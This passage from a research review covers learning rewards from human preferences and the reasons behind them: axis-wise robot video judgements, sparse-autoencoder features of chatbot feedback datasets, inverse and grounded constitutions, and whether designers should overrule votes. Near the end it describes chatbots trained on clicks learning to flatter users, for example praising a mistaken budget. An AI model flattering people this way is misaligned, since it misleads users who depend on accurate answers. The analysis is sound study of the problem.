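All of these methods treat a feature's importance as fixed, at least within a task. *Learning Contextually-Adaptive Rewards via Calibrated Features* (2025) instead models how that importance changes with context. People see two situations and say in which one the robot better respects a particular feature, such as keeping away from a laptop. They can also say that the two are equivalent, so the model learns which changes should make no difference. This is much closer to Dietrich and List's view that context affects which properties are salient.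 Because each answer concerns only one feature, a change in that feature's importance is harder to confuse with a change in something else.

### Letting people name what they compare

Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, asked people to compare videos of a robot along several axes, such as speed and hygiene. In the task of putting toast on a plate, the annotators made up the axes themselves. They used 41 different labels and made 1,477 judgements about 295 pairs of videos. The researchers supplied the axes for the other real-robot tasks.

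It can be hard to give a single overall ranking. One robot might pick up the toast with its metal fingers, which is unhygienic, while another uses the spatula but drops the toast. If people judge each axis separately, they don't have to decide which mistake is worse. A vision-language model (a network that processes images and text) takes the video and the name of an axis, and learns to score the video on that axis with the usual Bradley-Terry loss.

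The robot then trains on videos labelled with their scores, so it learns what fast, slow, clean and unhygienic attempts look like. Afterwards, the user asks for high scores on the axes they care about. To check whether the benefit came only from having more answers, Torne and colleagues trained another robot on about as many overall rankings as there were judgements on individual axes.

| Task | Overall rankings of as many pairs | About as many overall rankings as axis judgements | Judgements along axes |
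|---|---|---|---|
| Setting a table | 64% | 77% | 94% |
| Plating toast | 0% | 10% | 70% |
| Folding shorts | 25% | 30% | 55% |
| Putting a cube in a requested bowl | 43% | 19% | 81% |

The gains are large, and the number of answers doesn't explain them. For the shorts, collecting as many overall rankings as judgements along axes was impractical, but the researchers spent more time collecting the rankings. The cube task favours their method by design, because the robot can't learn from a fixed overall score which of three bowls the user wants this time. The results for the table and the toast are more convincing.

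In one simulated task, separate judgements helped a robot learn from confounded data. The robot had to put a nut on the right-hand peg quickly, but all the fast examples in its data used the left-hand peg. When trained with separate scores for speed and choice of peg, it learned to be fast and use the correct peg, taking 253 steps on average, compared with 392 for a robot trained on a matching number of overall rankings.

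Some of this benefit may come from how the robot used the scores. In another simulation, the full method succeeded 84% of the time, compared with 79% for the same number of overall rankings, a difference within the margin of error. When the researchers averaged the scores from the different axes into one number and used it to weight the training examples, success fell to 18%, so good information about each axis was not enough on its own.

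A judgement along an axis also isn't quite a reason, because someone can see that one robot is faster without caring about speed. The annotators describe how the videos differ, and the user decides later what to ask for. The system therefore doesn't rely on people's accounts of their own motives, but it also doesn't learn how a person would weigh hygiene against speed.

Annotators first judged whether the robot had made each fold in the shorts, then shifted to judging wrinkles and alignment as it improved. A fixed set of weights would have missed this change. Each judgement took a little over half as long as an overall ranking, because annotators could watch two videos once and answer about five questions. Each pair of videos therefore took roughly 2.7 times as long as it would have with a single question.

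### Separating the sources of gain

To rule out the other explanations, an experiment needs to compare training on reasons with training on extra rankings and with some form of regularisation. It should also test the models on examples that separate features that occurred together in training. No experiment described here does all of this with reasons that people gave for their own choices.

| What people or programs provided | Compared with extra rankings | Compared with regularisation or random reasons | Separated features at test | Source of the reasons |
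|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main feature (cars) | no | in simulation | no | people and programs |
| Ticked reasons (off-road robot) | no | yes | no | people |
| Optional explanations (robot among people) | in simulation | no | no | people and programs |
| Short reasons (cubes) | yes | no | yes | programs |
| Feature judgements (mushrooms) | no | no | no | people taught a rule, and programs |
| Judgements along axes (toast and pegs) | yes | no | in simulation | people, for the real robot |

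The cube experiments are the best evidence that reasons can identify the right feature. Regularisation can produce a similar gain, as the off-road robot best shows. These results are compatible because only the cube experiments tested what happens when a misleading feature's correlation with preference reverses.

Random reasons are a particularly useful control. *Visual Grounding Methods for VQA are Working for the Wrong Reasons!* (2020) used them to examine systems that answer questions about pictures. Two methods trained such systems to pay attention to the parts of a picture that people considered relevant, and raised accuracy on a difficult test from 40% to 47% with one and 50% with the other. But accuracy also improved when the researchers chose the parts at random, even if they chose new ones on every pass through the data. The gains apparently came from the extra training constraint,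 not from what people had pointed out.

Basu and colleagues ran a similar check in simulation and got the opposite result. When simulated drivers named features at random, their answers gave no advantage over comparisons alone. However, that model had only seven weights to learn, so it needed regularisation much less than a large network does.

Shuffling the reasons in ReCouPLe's cube experiments would change nothing, because they were all the same. The wording may not have mattered much either, because any fixed sentence would have made the reward model use one feature to explain the choices in both tasks, as long as the sentence's vector pointed in broadly the same direction as those of both task descriptions. The reasons may have helped because they were the same in both tasks, rather than because they mentioned size.

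This control would work better in another of Hwang's experiments, in which background colour was correlated with preference and each task had four or five possible reasons. After the researchers swapped the backgrounds, the looser version of ReCouPLe was 79% accurate on one task and 90% on the other, compared with 37% and 23% for a model trained on both tasks without reasons. If shuffling the reasons between pairs removed most of that advantage, it would be good evidence that the content of the reasons had made the difference.

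## Recovering reasons from language-model feedback and deciding which to follow

Companies that train chatbots have hundreds of thousands of records of which answer people preferred, but not why, and they can't easily go back and ask. Several groups have tried to recover the reasons from the answers. Their methods can find features that predict people's choices and describe those features in words. It is harder to tell whether the features influenced the choices, and harder still to decide what a chatbot should do if people reward something they arguably shouldn't.

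### Splitting answers into readable parts

A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites a long list of numbers as a sum of a few simpler parts. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, use one to describe how the two answers in a comparison differ. They first convert each answer into an embedding $e$, a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its meaning, and subtract one answer's embedding from the other's. The autoencoder then approximates the difference:

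$$e_A - e_B \approx \sum_{j=1}^{32} z_j v_j.$$

Each $v_j$ is a direction the network learned from the whole dataset, and $z_j$ is how far the two answers in this pair differ along it. A positive $z_j$ means answer A has more of the feature, and a negative one means B does. Training pushes most of the values to zero, so the answers in a typical pair differ on only about four of the 32 features.

This step shows which preferences a dataset could reveal, without using people's choices. Nobody can express a preference for formality, for example, if the two answers are always equally formal. Participants in two of the datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment, got the same instruction, to talk to a chatbot about values. PRISM's answers came from 21 models, and its pairs differ mostly in style, tone and whether the model refused. For Community Alignment, a single model was asked to write four answers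 with diverse values, so its pairs differ more in what they recommend.

To name each feature, Movva and colleagues show GPT-5 five pairs with large values of $z_j$ and ask what distinguishes the answers. A smaller model then reads 300 new pairs and judges which answer fits the description better. If its judgements don't correlate with $z_j$, the researchers drop the feature. On average, about 20 of the 32 features pass. When the researchers replace the autoencoder with principal components, a standard way of summarising such data, only about five pass.

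Only then do the choices come in. For each feature, the researchers fit

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta_j z_j + \gamma \ell),$$

where $\ell$ is the difference in word count. Suppose $\beta_j$ is 0.4 for headings and lists, and $z_j$ is measured in standard deviations. If two answers are equally long and otherwise evenly matched, an answer that is one standard deviation higher on this feature wins 60% of the time.

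### What the features show

Movva and colleagues applied this method to seven datasets: LMArena (a website where visitors vote between two models' answers), Community Alignment, PRISM, HH-RLHF, Reddit votes, PKU-SafeRLHF and a mixture used to train the Tulu 3 model. They also trained ordinary reward models on the same data for comparison. The features alone gave an average ROC-AUC of 0.67, against 0.77 for the reward models and 0.5 for guessing. The features therefore achieved about two thirds of the reward models' improvement over guessing. They also had 84% of the full embeddings' predictive power.

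Here are some of the features, with the change in an answer's chance of winning after allowing for length.

| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | refuses the request | −31 |
| LMArena | uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
| HH-RLHF | helps with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
| HH-RLHF | gives advice instead of asking a clarifying question | +7 |
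| PRISM | won't give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
| PRISM | has a neutral, formal tone | +9 |
| Community Alignment | emphasises sustainability | −34 |
| Community Alignment | suggests practical steps, not a change of mindset | +17 |
| Reddit | offers anecdotes or encouragement instead of guidance | +10 |

People in most of the datasets liked direct answers and structured formatting, but many preferences conflicted between datasets. Flippant jokes helped an answer on Reddit and LMArena but hurt it in HH-RLHF. Developers often combine such datasets, and a single score fitted to the mixture will average these conflicting preferences.

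The list has an important gap because this method would largely miss accuracy, which is probably the best reason to prefer one answer to another. Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as maths problems, partly because embeddings are unlikely to capture whether an answer is right.

### Building the features into the reward model

Movva and colleagues analyse the data that developers use to train reward models, whereas two systems from 2025 put a sparse autoencoder inside the reward model itself. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one behind DeepHalo, describe one of these systems, SARM, in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*. SARM converts a language model's internal state halfway through its layers into tens of thousands of features, nearly all of them zero for any one answer. The score is a weighted sum of the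 active features, $r = \sum_i w_i z_i$, so a developer can see how much each one contributed.

One feature with a negative weight is active on harmful or illegal advice, such as how to delete the evidence of a theft. Another, with a positive weight, is active on text that GPT-4o described as ethical considerations. Examples include a warning never to ask for sensitive information by email, but also "feel free to ask", a stock ending for chatbot answers, so the description may be too generous.

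SARM's weights are also easy to change. When Zhang and colleagues multiplied the weight on one safety feature, the scores of good answers to safety questions rose, while those of other answers barely changed. The largest version of SARM scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models, higher than all the 2025 models they compared it with. Replacing the trained autoencoder with a random layer of the same size lowered the score to 68.4.

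*SparseRM* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) needs less than 1% of the usual number of trainable parameters. It starts with an existing trained autoencoder and counts how often each feature is active in preferred and rejected answers. It keeps the 128 features that favour preferred answers most and the 128 that favour rejected ones most. It then projects the model's internal state onto these 256 directions, and a small network turns the results into a score. Because that network can combine the directions in complicated ways, a developer can't read a single weight for each direction, as they can for each feature in SARM.

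| What the small network receives | SafeRLHF | Red-Teaming | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected directions | 94.4% | 90.2% | 93.6% |
| Random directions | 93.0% | 88.0% | 90.7% |
| The model's whole internal state | 94.7% | 90.3% | 93.6% |

Random directions (middle row), which correspond to no particular idea, predict preferences almost as well as the selected ones, probably because a few hundred random projections preserve much of the original information. So a reward model can score between 88% and 93% on these tests using directions that don't represent reasons. However, when Liu and colleagues used the reward models to filter new training data, the selected directions did 0.3 to 1.2 points better than the whole internal state. They attribute this small advantage to the selected directions being less sensitive to distribution shift.

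### When a predictor isn't a reason

The strongest negative feature in the table is an emphasis on sustainability. When Movva and colleagues read the examples, they found that sustainability wasn't relevant to the questions. Someone who asks for a birthday present and gets a paragraph about recycling may object to the digression, even if they care about the environment. Indifference to the environment seems a less likely explanation, since 75% of the people in Community Alignment described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. A reward model that learned to penalise sustainability would then mark down a good answer about home insulation.

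Movva and colleagues state that they can't be sure any of their features affects people's choices. Their regressions control only for length, so an effect attributed to one feature may come from another that tends to occur with it. In one encouraging check, they used explanations that some people in Community Alignment had written for their preferences. A language model judged that 60% of these explanations matched at least one feature active in that pair of answers, compared with 33% for inactive features. The features are therefore related to the reasons people give, though people's explanations can be wrong too.

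Length is a harder case. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) studied 1,396 people in PRISM who had said how much they cared about seven qualities, such as factual accuracy and safety, before rating 29,347 answers on a 100-point scale. Nobody had asked them about length, but among answers to the same prompt, length was more strongly associated with ratings than any other feature the researchers measured. An increase of one standard deviation in length was associated with a rating 5.6 points higher, compared with 3.7 points for relevance to the prompt.

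People may have favored longer answers because they took length as a sign of quality, rather than because they wanted more words. They perceived longer answers as more factual and informative, and half of the answers had no more than 57 words, so a longer one may often have been better. When people explained particular choices, their reasons closely followed the qualities they said they had perceived and had almost no connection with measured features such as length. Chen and colleagues caution that people gave the reasons and the perceptions together, after the conversation, so each may have influenced the other.

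An experiment could separate these explanations by padding an answer without adding information. If people like length itself, they should prefer the padded answer even when they know it is padded. If they want information and can tell when they are getting it, padding shouldn't help. A third possibility is that people want information and padding fools them. Length would then still affect their choices, but a chatbot that gave them longer answers for that reason would not be giving them what they wanted.

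### Turning choices into principles

Constitutional AI is a training method in which a language model judges answers against a written list of principles, called a constitution. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, run this backwards. They start with people's choices and look for the short list of principles $c$ that best allows a language model to reproduce them:

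$$\max_c \; \text{agreement}\big(\text{people's choices},\ \text{model's choices given } c\big), \qquad |c| \le n.$$

A language model suggests principles that might explain each comparison, such as "select the more polite output". The program groups similar suggestions, keeps one from each group, and has the model apply each principle to every comparison. It discards principles that rarely apply or are wrong more often than right, and keeps the best $n$ of the rest.

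In one test, the researchers took 65 comparisons and reversed the majority's choice in each. They then asked GPT-4o to predict 65 new reversed choices. With no constitution, it was right 27% of the time, because it tended to choose the answers people had liked. With the inferred constitution, it was right 66% of the time. GPT-3.5-Turbo, given the same constitution, did no better than chance.

This shows that the method can adapt to unusual preferences. But nobody had made those choices, so the principles that explained them can't have been anyone's reasons. The method can therefore reconstruct choices well even when there are no reasons to recover, and Findeis and colleagues acknowledge that different constitutions can fit the same data. When Movva and colleagues compared the ten best features from each method on five datasets, 43 of their 50 were significant predictors of people's choices,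 against 28 of 50 from Inverse Constitutional AI. More of their features predicted what people chose, but this doesn't establish that those features were people's reasons.

### Reasons written by machines

Another approach is to have a language model write a reason for each choice and then train on the reasons. Just and colleagues did this in *Data-Centric Human Preference Optimization with Rationales* (2024) and reported that it made learning more efficient and the resulting models less wordy. *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (2025) describes a more structured version, in which a model such as GPT-4o infers which features probably led to each choice, picking one of five options on each of five dimensions. The options for style, for example, are clarity, conciseness, format, vividness and consistency.

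A machine-written reason contains no new information about the person who chose, because the language model infers it from the prompt, the two answers and the choice, all of which the learner already has. It can add a general theory of what people like, as a stranger explaining the choice might. For example, someone who picks Brown University over Penn State probably prefers small classes, not names that come early in the alphabet. A reward model that starts from raw embeddings lacks such a theory.

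That example comes from Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, who tested how much such knowledge helps. A language model wrote reasons for choosing each option in a set of moral dilemmas and a set of films, then condensed them into ten dimensions per set, such as "privacy" or "emotional depth". About 450 people per set then made 20 choices each. A preference model restricted to the ten dimensions predicted a person's other choices better than one restricted to ten random directions, by 8.1 percentage points for dilemmas and 6.8 for films. Ten unnamed directions chosen by principal component analysis did about as well for films and somewhat worse for dilemmas. So part of the benefit came from finding the main ways the options differed rather than from describing them in words.

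People can respond to reasons that have been named. After each choice, some participants saw the model's guesses about what they liked and could accept or remove each one, while others could adjust each guess on a scale from "skip" to "love".

| What people could do | Gain in accuracy, dilemmas | Gain in accuracy, films |
|---|---|---|
| Accept or remove each guess | +4.5 points | none |
| Change each guess on the scale | +2.3 points | +2.6 points |

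In all four cases, people preferred the summary of their tastes that used their feedback to one that used only their choices, even for films, where the feedback didn't improve predictions. They may have preferred a flattering description of themselves, as when someone claims to love serious films but watches action films. Their approval is therefore poor evidence of what drove their choices. It may be better evidence of the preferences they would like a system to act on, which could be what matters for a recommendation.

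### Starting from people's own reasons

Someone tells a chatbot, "I have a flurk in my glooben!" Two replies politely ask what this means, and annotators prefer the longer one. They explain that the shorter one sounds a little snarky because it asks the user to rephrase the question in English. A language model asked to explain the choice might well say instead that the longer reply is more complete.

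Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Preferences*, use this example from HelpSteer2, a dataset in which annotators explain their choices, to argue that choices alone leave the principles behind them open. Their method, Grounded Constitutional AI, has a language model rewrite the annotators' explanations as general principles. It groups these and scores each summary by how well it predicts the choices to which it applies:

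$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{correct predictions}}{\text{relevant comparisons} + 9}.$$

Adding 9 to the number of relevant comparisons in the denominator lowers the scores of principles that rarely apply. A principle that is right in both comparisons where it is relevant scores 2/11 = 0.18, while one that is right in 70 of 100 relevant comparisons scores 0.64. This check matters because the annotators could have invented their explanations after the fact.

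The method also draws on statements from PRISM participants, who, before using any chatbot, described the principles they thought AI should follow. Bell and colleagues added these because annotators giving feedback on ordinary conversations rarely mention the worst things a chatbot could do. If a model already refuses to help with poisonings, annotators have little reason to mention poisoning. Words related to fairness appeared in 11.5% of the PRISM statements and 0.7% of the HelpSteer2 explanations. The final constitution had five principles from each source.

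They compared it with a constitution from Inverse Constitutional AI in a survey of 101 people, of whom 51 saw both constitutions whole.

| Question | Preferred Grounded | Preferred Inverse | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which would you prefer personally? | 41 | 10 | 0 |
| Which should govern AI for the US population? | 40 | 10 | 1 |
| Which has the better moral grounding? | 43 | 2 | 6 |
| Which would a diverse community more readily accept? | 25 | 10 | 16 |

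The other 50 people rated principles one at a time, and the advantage disappeared. There was no significant difference in whether people agreed with the principles, or in their ratings on six of seven qualities. On the seventh, fairness, the principles from Inverse Constitutional AI did slightly better. Bell and colleagues conclude that people judge a constitution as a whole, which seems right, since a list of unobjectionable principles can still leave out honesty.

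The researchers also trained a small model on each constitution. The two models scored almost the same on tests of knowledge and social bias. But on 100 prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model trained on the grounded constitution made harmful or violent suggestions in 11% of its answers, compared with 37% for the other model.

These differences are large, but it isn't clear that annotators' reasons produced them. The grounded constitution also had the statements of values from PRISM, which the other constitution lacked. All 70 survey responses that mentioned safety, ethics or fairness favoured the grounded constitution, and those subjects are far more common in PRISM. Adding the same statements to a constitution inferred from choices alone would show how much the reasons contributed.

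### The right choice for the wrong reason

These methods may find that flattery is part of what moves people. We can describe this problem precisely with Dietrich and List's theory, which gives a formula for turning a set of salient properties $M$ into a preference order. We can apply the same formula to the set $N$ of properties that ought to count and see whether the two orders agree.

In this example, someone asks a chatbot to check a budget. Correctness has a weight of 2 and flattery a weight of 1, and we assume that only correctness should count here. The table gives the probability of choosing the first answer in each pair, calculated with the logistic function as before.

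| Pair of answers | Only flattery is salient | Only correctness is salient |
|---|---|---|
| Flattering and correct, or blunt and mistaken | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| Flattering and mistaken, or blunt and correct | 0.73 | 0.12 |

In the first pair, the person moved by flattery has the right preference for the wrong reason. This causes no problem until the chatbot makes a mistake and compliments them on their budgeting. A developer who looked only at pairs of the first kind would have no reason to worry, just as nobody could tell from the original pairs of boxes whether the robot's owner cared about size or redness.

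A person can also consider both properties but give too much weight to flattery. Reminding them to check the figures then won't be enough to change their preference.

### Following standards instead of preferences

Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll and colleagues argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) that preferences are the wrong target in the first place. They make three main points:

- Preferences leave out much of what people value. Words such as "honest" or "cruel" describe an action and judge it at once, and a ranking keeps only the judgement. People may also hold values that they can't trade off on a single scale.
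- Expected utility theory, the usual standard of rational choice, doesn't settle which preferences are acceptable. Someone who consistently prefers flattery to the truth satisfies it perfectly.
- An AI system should therefore follow standards suited to its social role, such as that of a general-purpose assistant, and the people it affects should negotiate and agree on those standards.

We already treat many human roles this way. A good editor tells an author that a chapter doesn't work, even though the author would rather hear that it does. The author's immediate reaction is some evidence about the editor's manner but very little about the quality of the advice.

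Grounded Constitutional AI could supply a first draft of such standards, since it collects what many people say an AI system should do. Bell and colleagues present the resulting principles only as candidates. They point out that the scores in their method are far removed from human approval and that the people whose words went into the principles have not seen them. They want developers to check a constitution with the people it affects before using it.

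Agreeing on standards still relies on preferences. Bell and colleagues tested their constitution by asking people which of two constitutions they preferred. The defence is that these preferences concern how an assistant should behave in general, which people can discuss and give reasons for, whereas a click on an answer may reflect a momentary reaction to its tone. But the result still depends on how the organisers run the vote. Participants' average agreement with the individual principles was about 4.4 to 4.6 out of 5 for both constitutions, so a vote on one principle at a time would have approved nearly anything in either.

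### Overruling what people choose

The opposing view is that designers should not decide which of people's reasons are good. Gul and Pesendorfer's complaint about economists who claim to know what would make people happy applies even more strongly to a company whose chatbot answers questions from much of the public.

Many LMArena visitors had voted for an answer that complied with a toxic request over one that refused. Movva and colleagues reversed up to 1,000 of the clearest of these votes before training a reward model. Its accuracy on the safety questions in RewardBench 2 rose from 9% to 46%, where guessing would get 25%, and its performance on other questions didn't suffer. This is hard to fault as engineering, but each reversed vote records a preference that the voter didn't have. Deleting the votes and adding examples written by the developers would reach a similar result more honestly,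 because it would keep what the public chose separate from what the company decided.

The sustainability example shows why restraint is needed in overruling people's votes. A developer who saw that people marked down answers about the environment might have concluded that their reasons were bad and reversed those votes too, to correct a prejudice that the voters probably didn't have. Anyone who wants to overrule a motivating reason first has to identify it, and the evidence from predictive features is usually too weak for that.

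Leaving people's choices alone isn't neutral either, because a company still decides whom to ask, what to show them and how to combine their answers. A chatbot trained on millions of clicks will also flatter people who never asked for flattery. A designer can depart from people's clicks for those people's reasons rather than the designer's own. For example, if people reward long answers because they want information, a system that gives them the information in fewer words gives them what they wanted.

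People sometimes say what they want. Chen and colleagues found that people who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ratings, so such requests deserve to be taken seriously. Their program detected requests for brevity from only 7% of people, though it missed many indirect ones. There is little to gain from second-guessing a preference that is a matter of taste. Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of the people in Community Alignment prefer paragraphs to bullet points, unlike the majority, and they suggest letting a chatbot adapt to individuals' formatting preferences but not to their politics.

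Flattery is hardest to judge when the person knows it is flattery and still wants it. A novelist halfway through a first draft may want to hear only what is good about it, and a designer who insists that the model criticise it anyway would need a better reason than a general belief in candour. A nurse who wants praise for a dosage calculation is different because an error could harm the patient.
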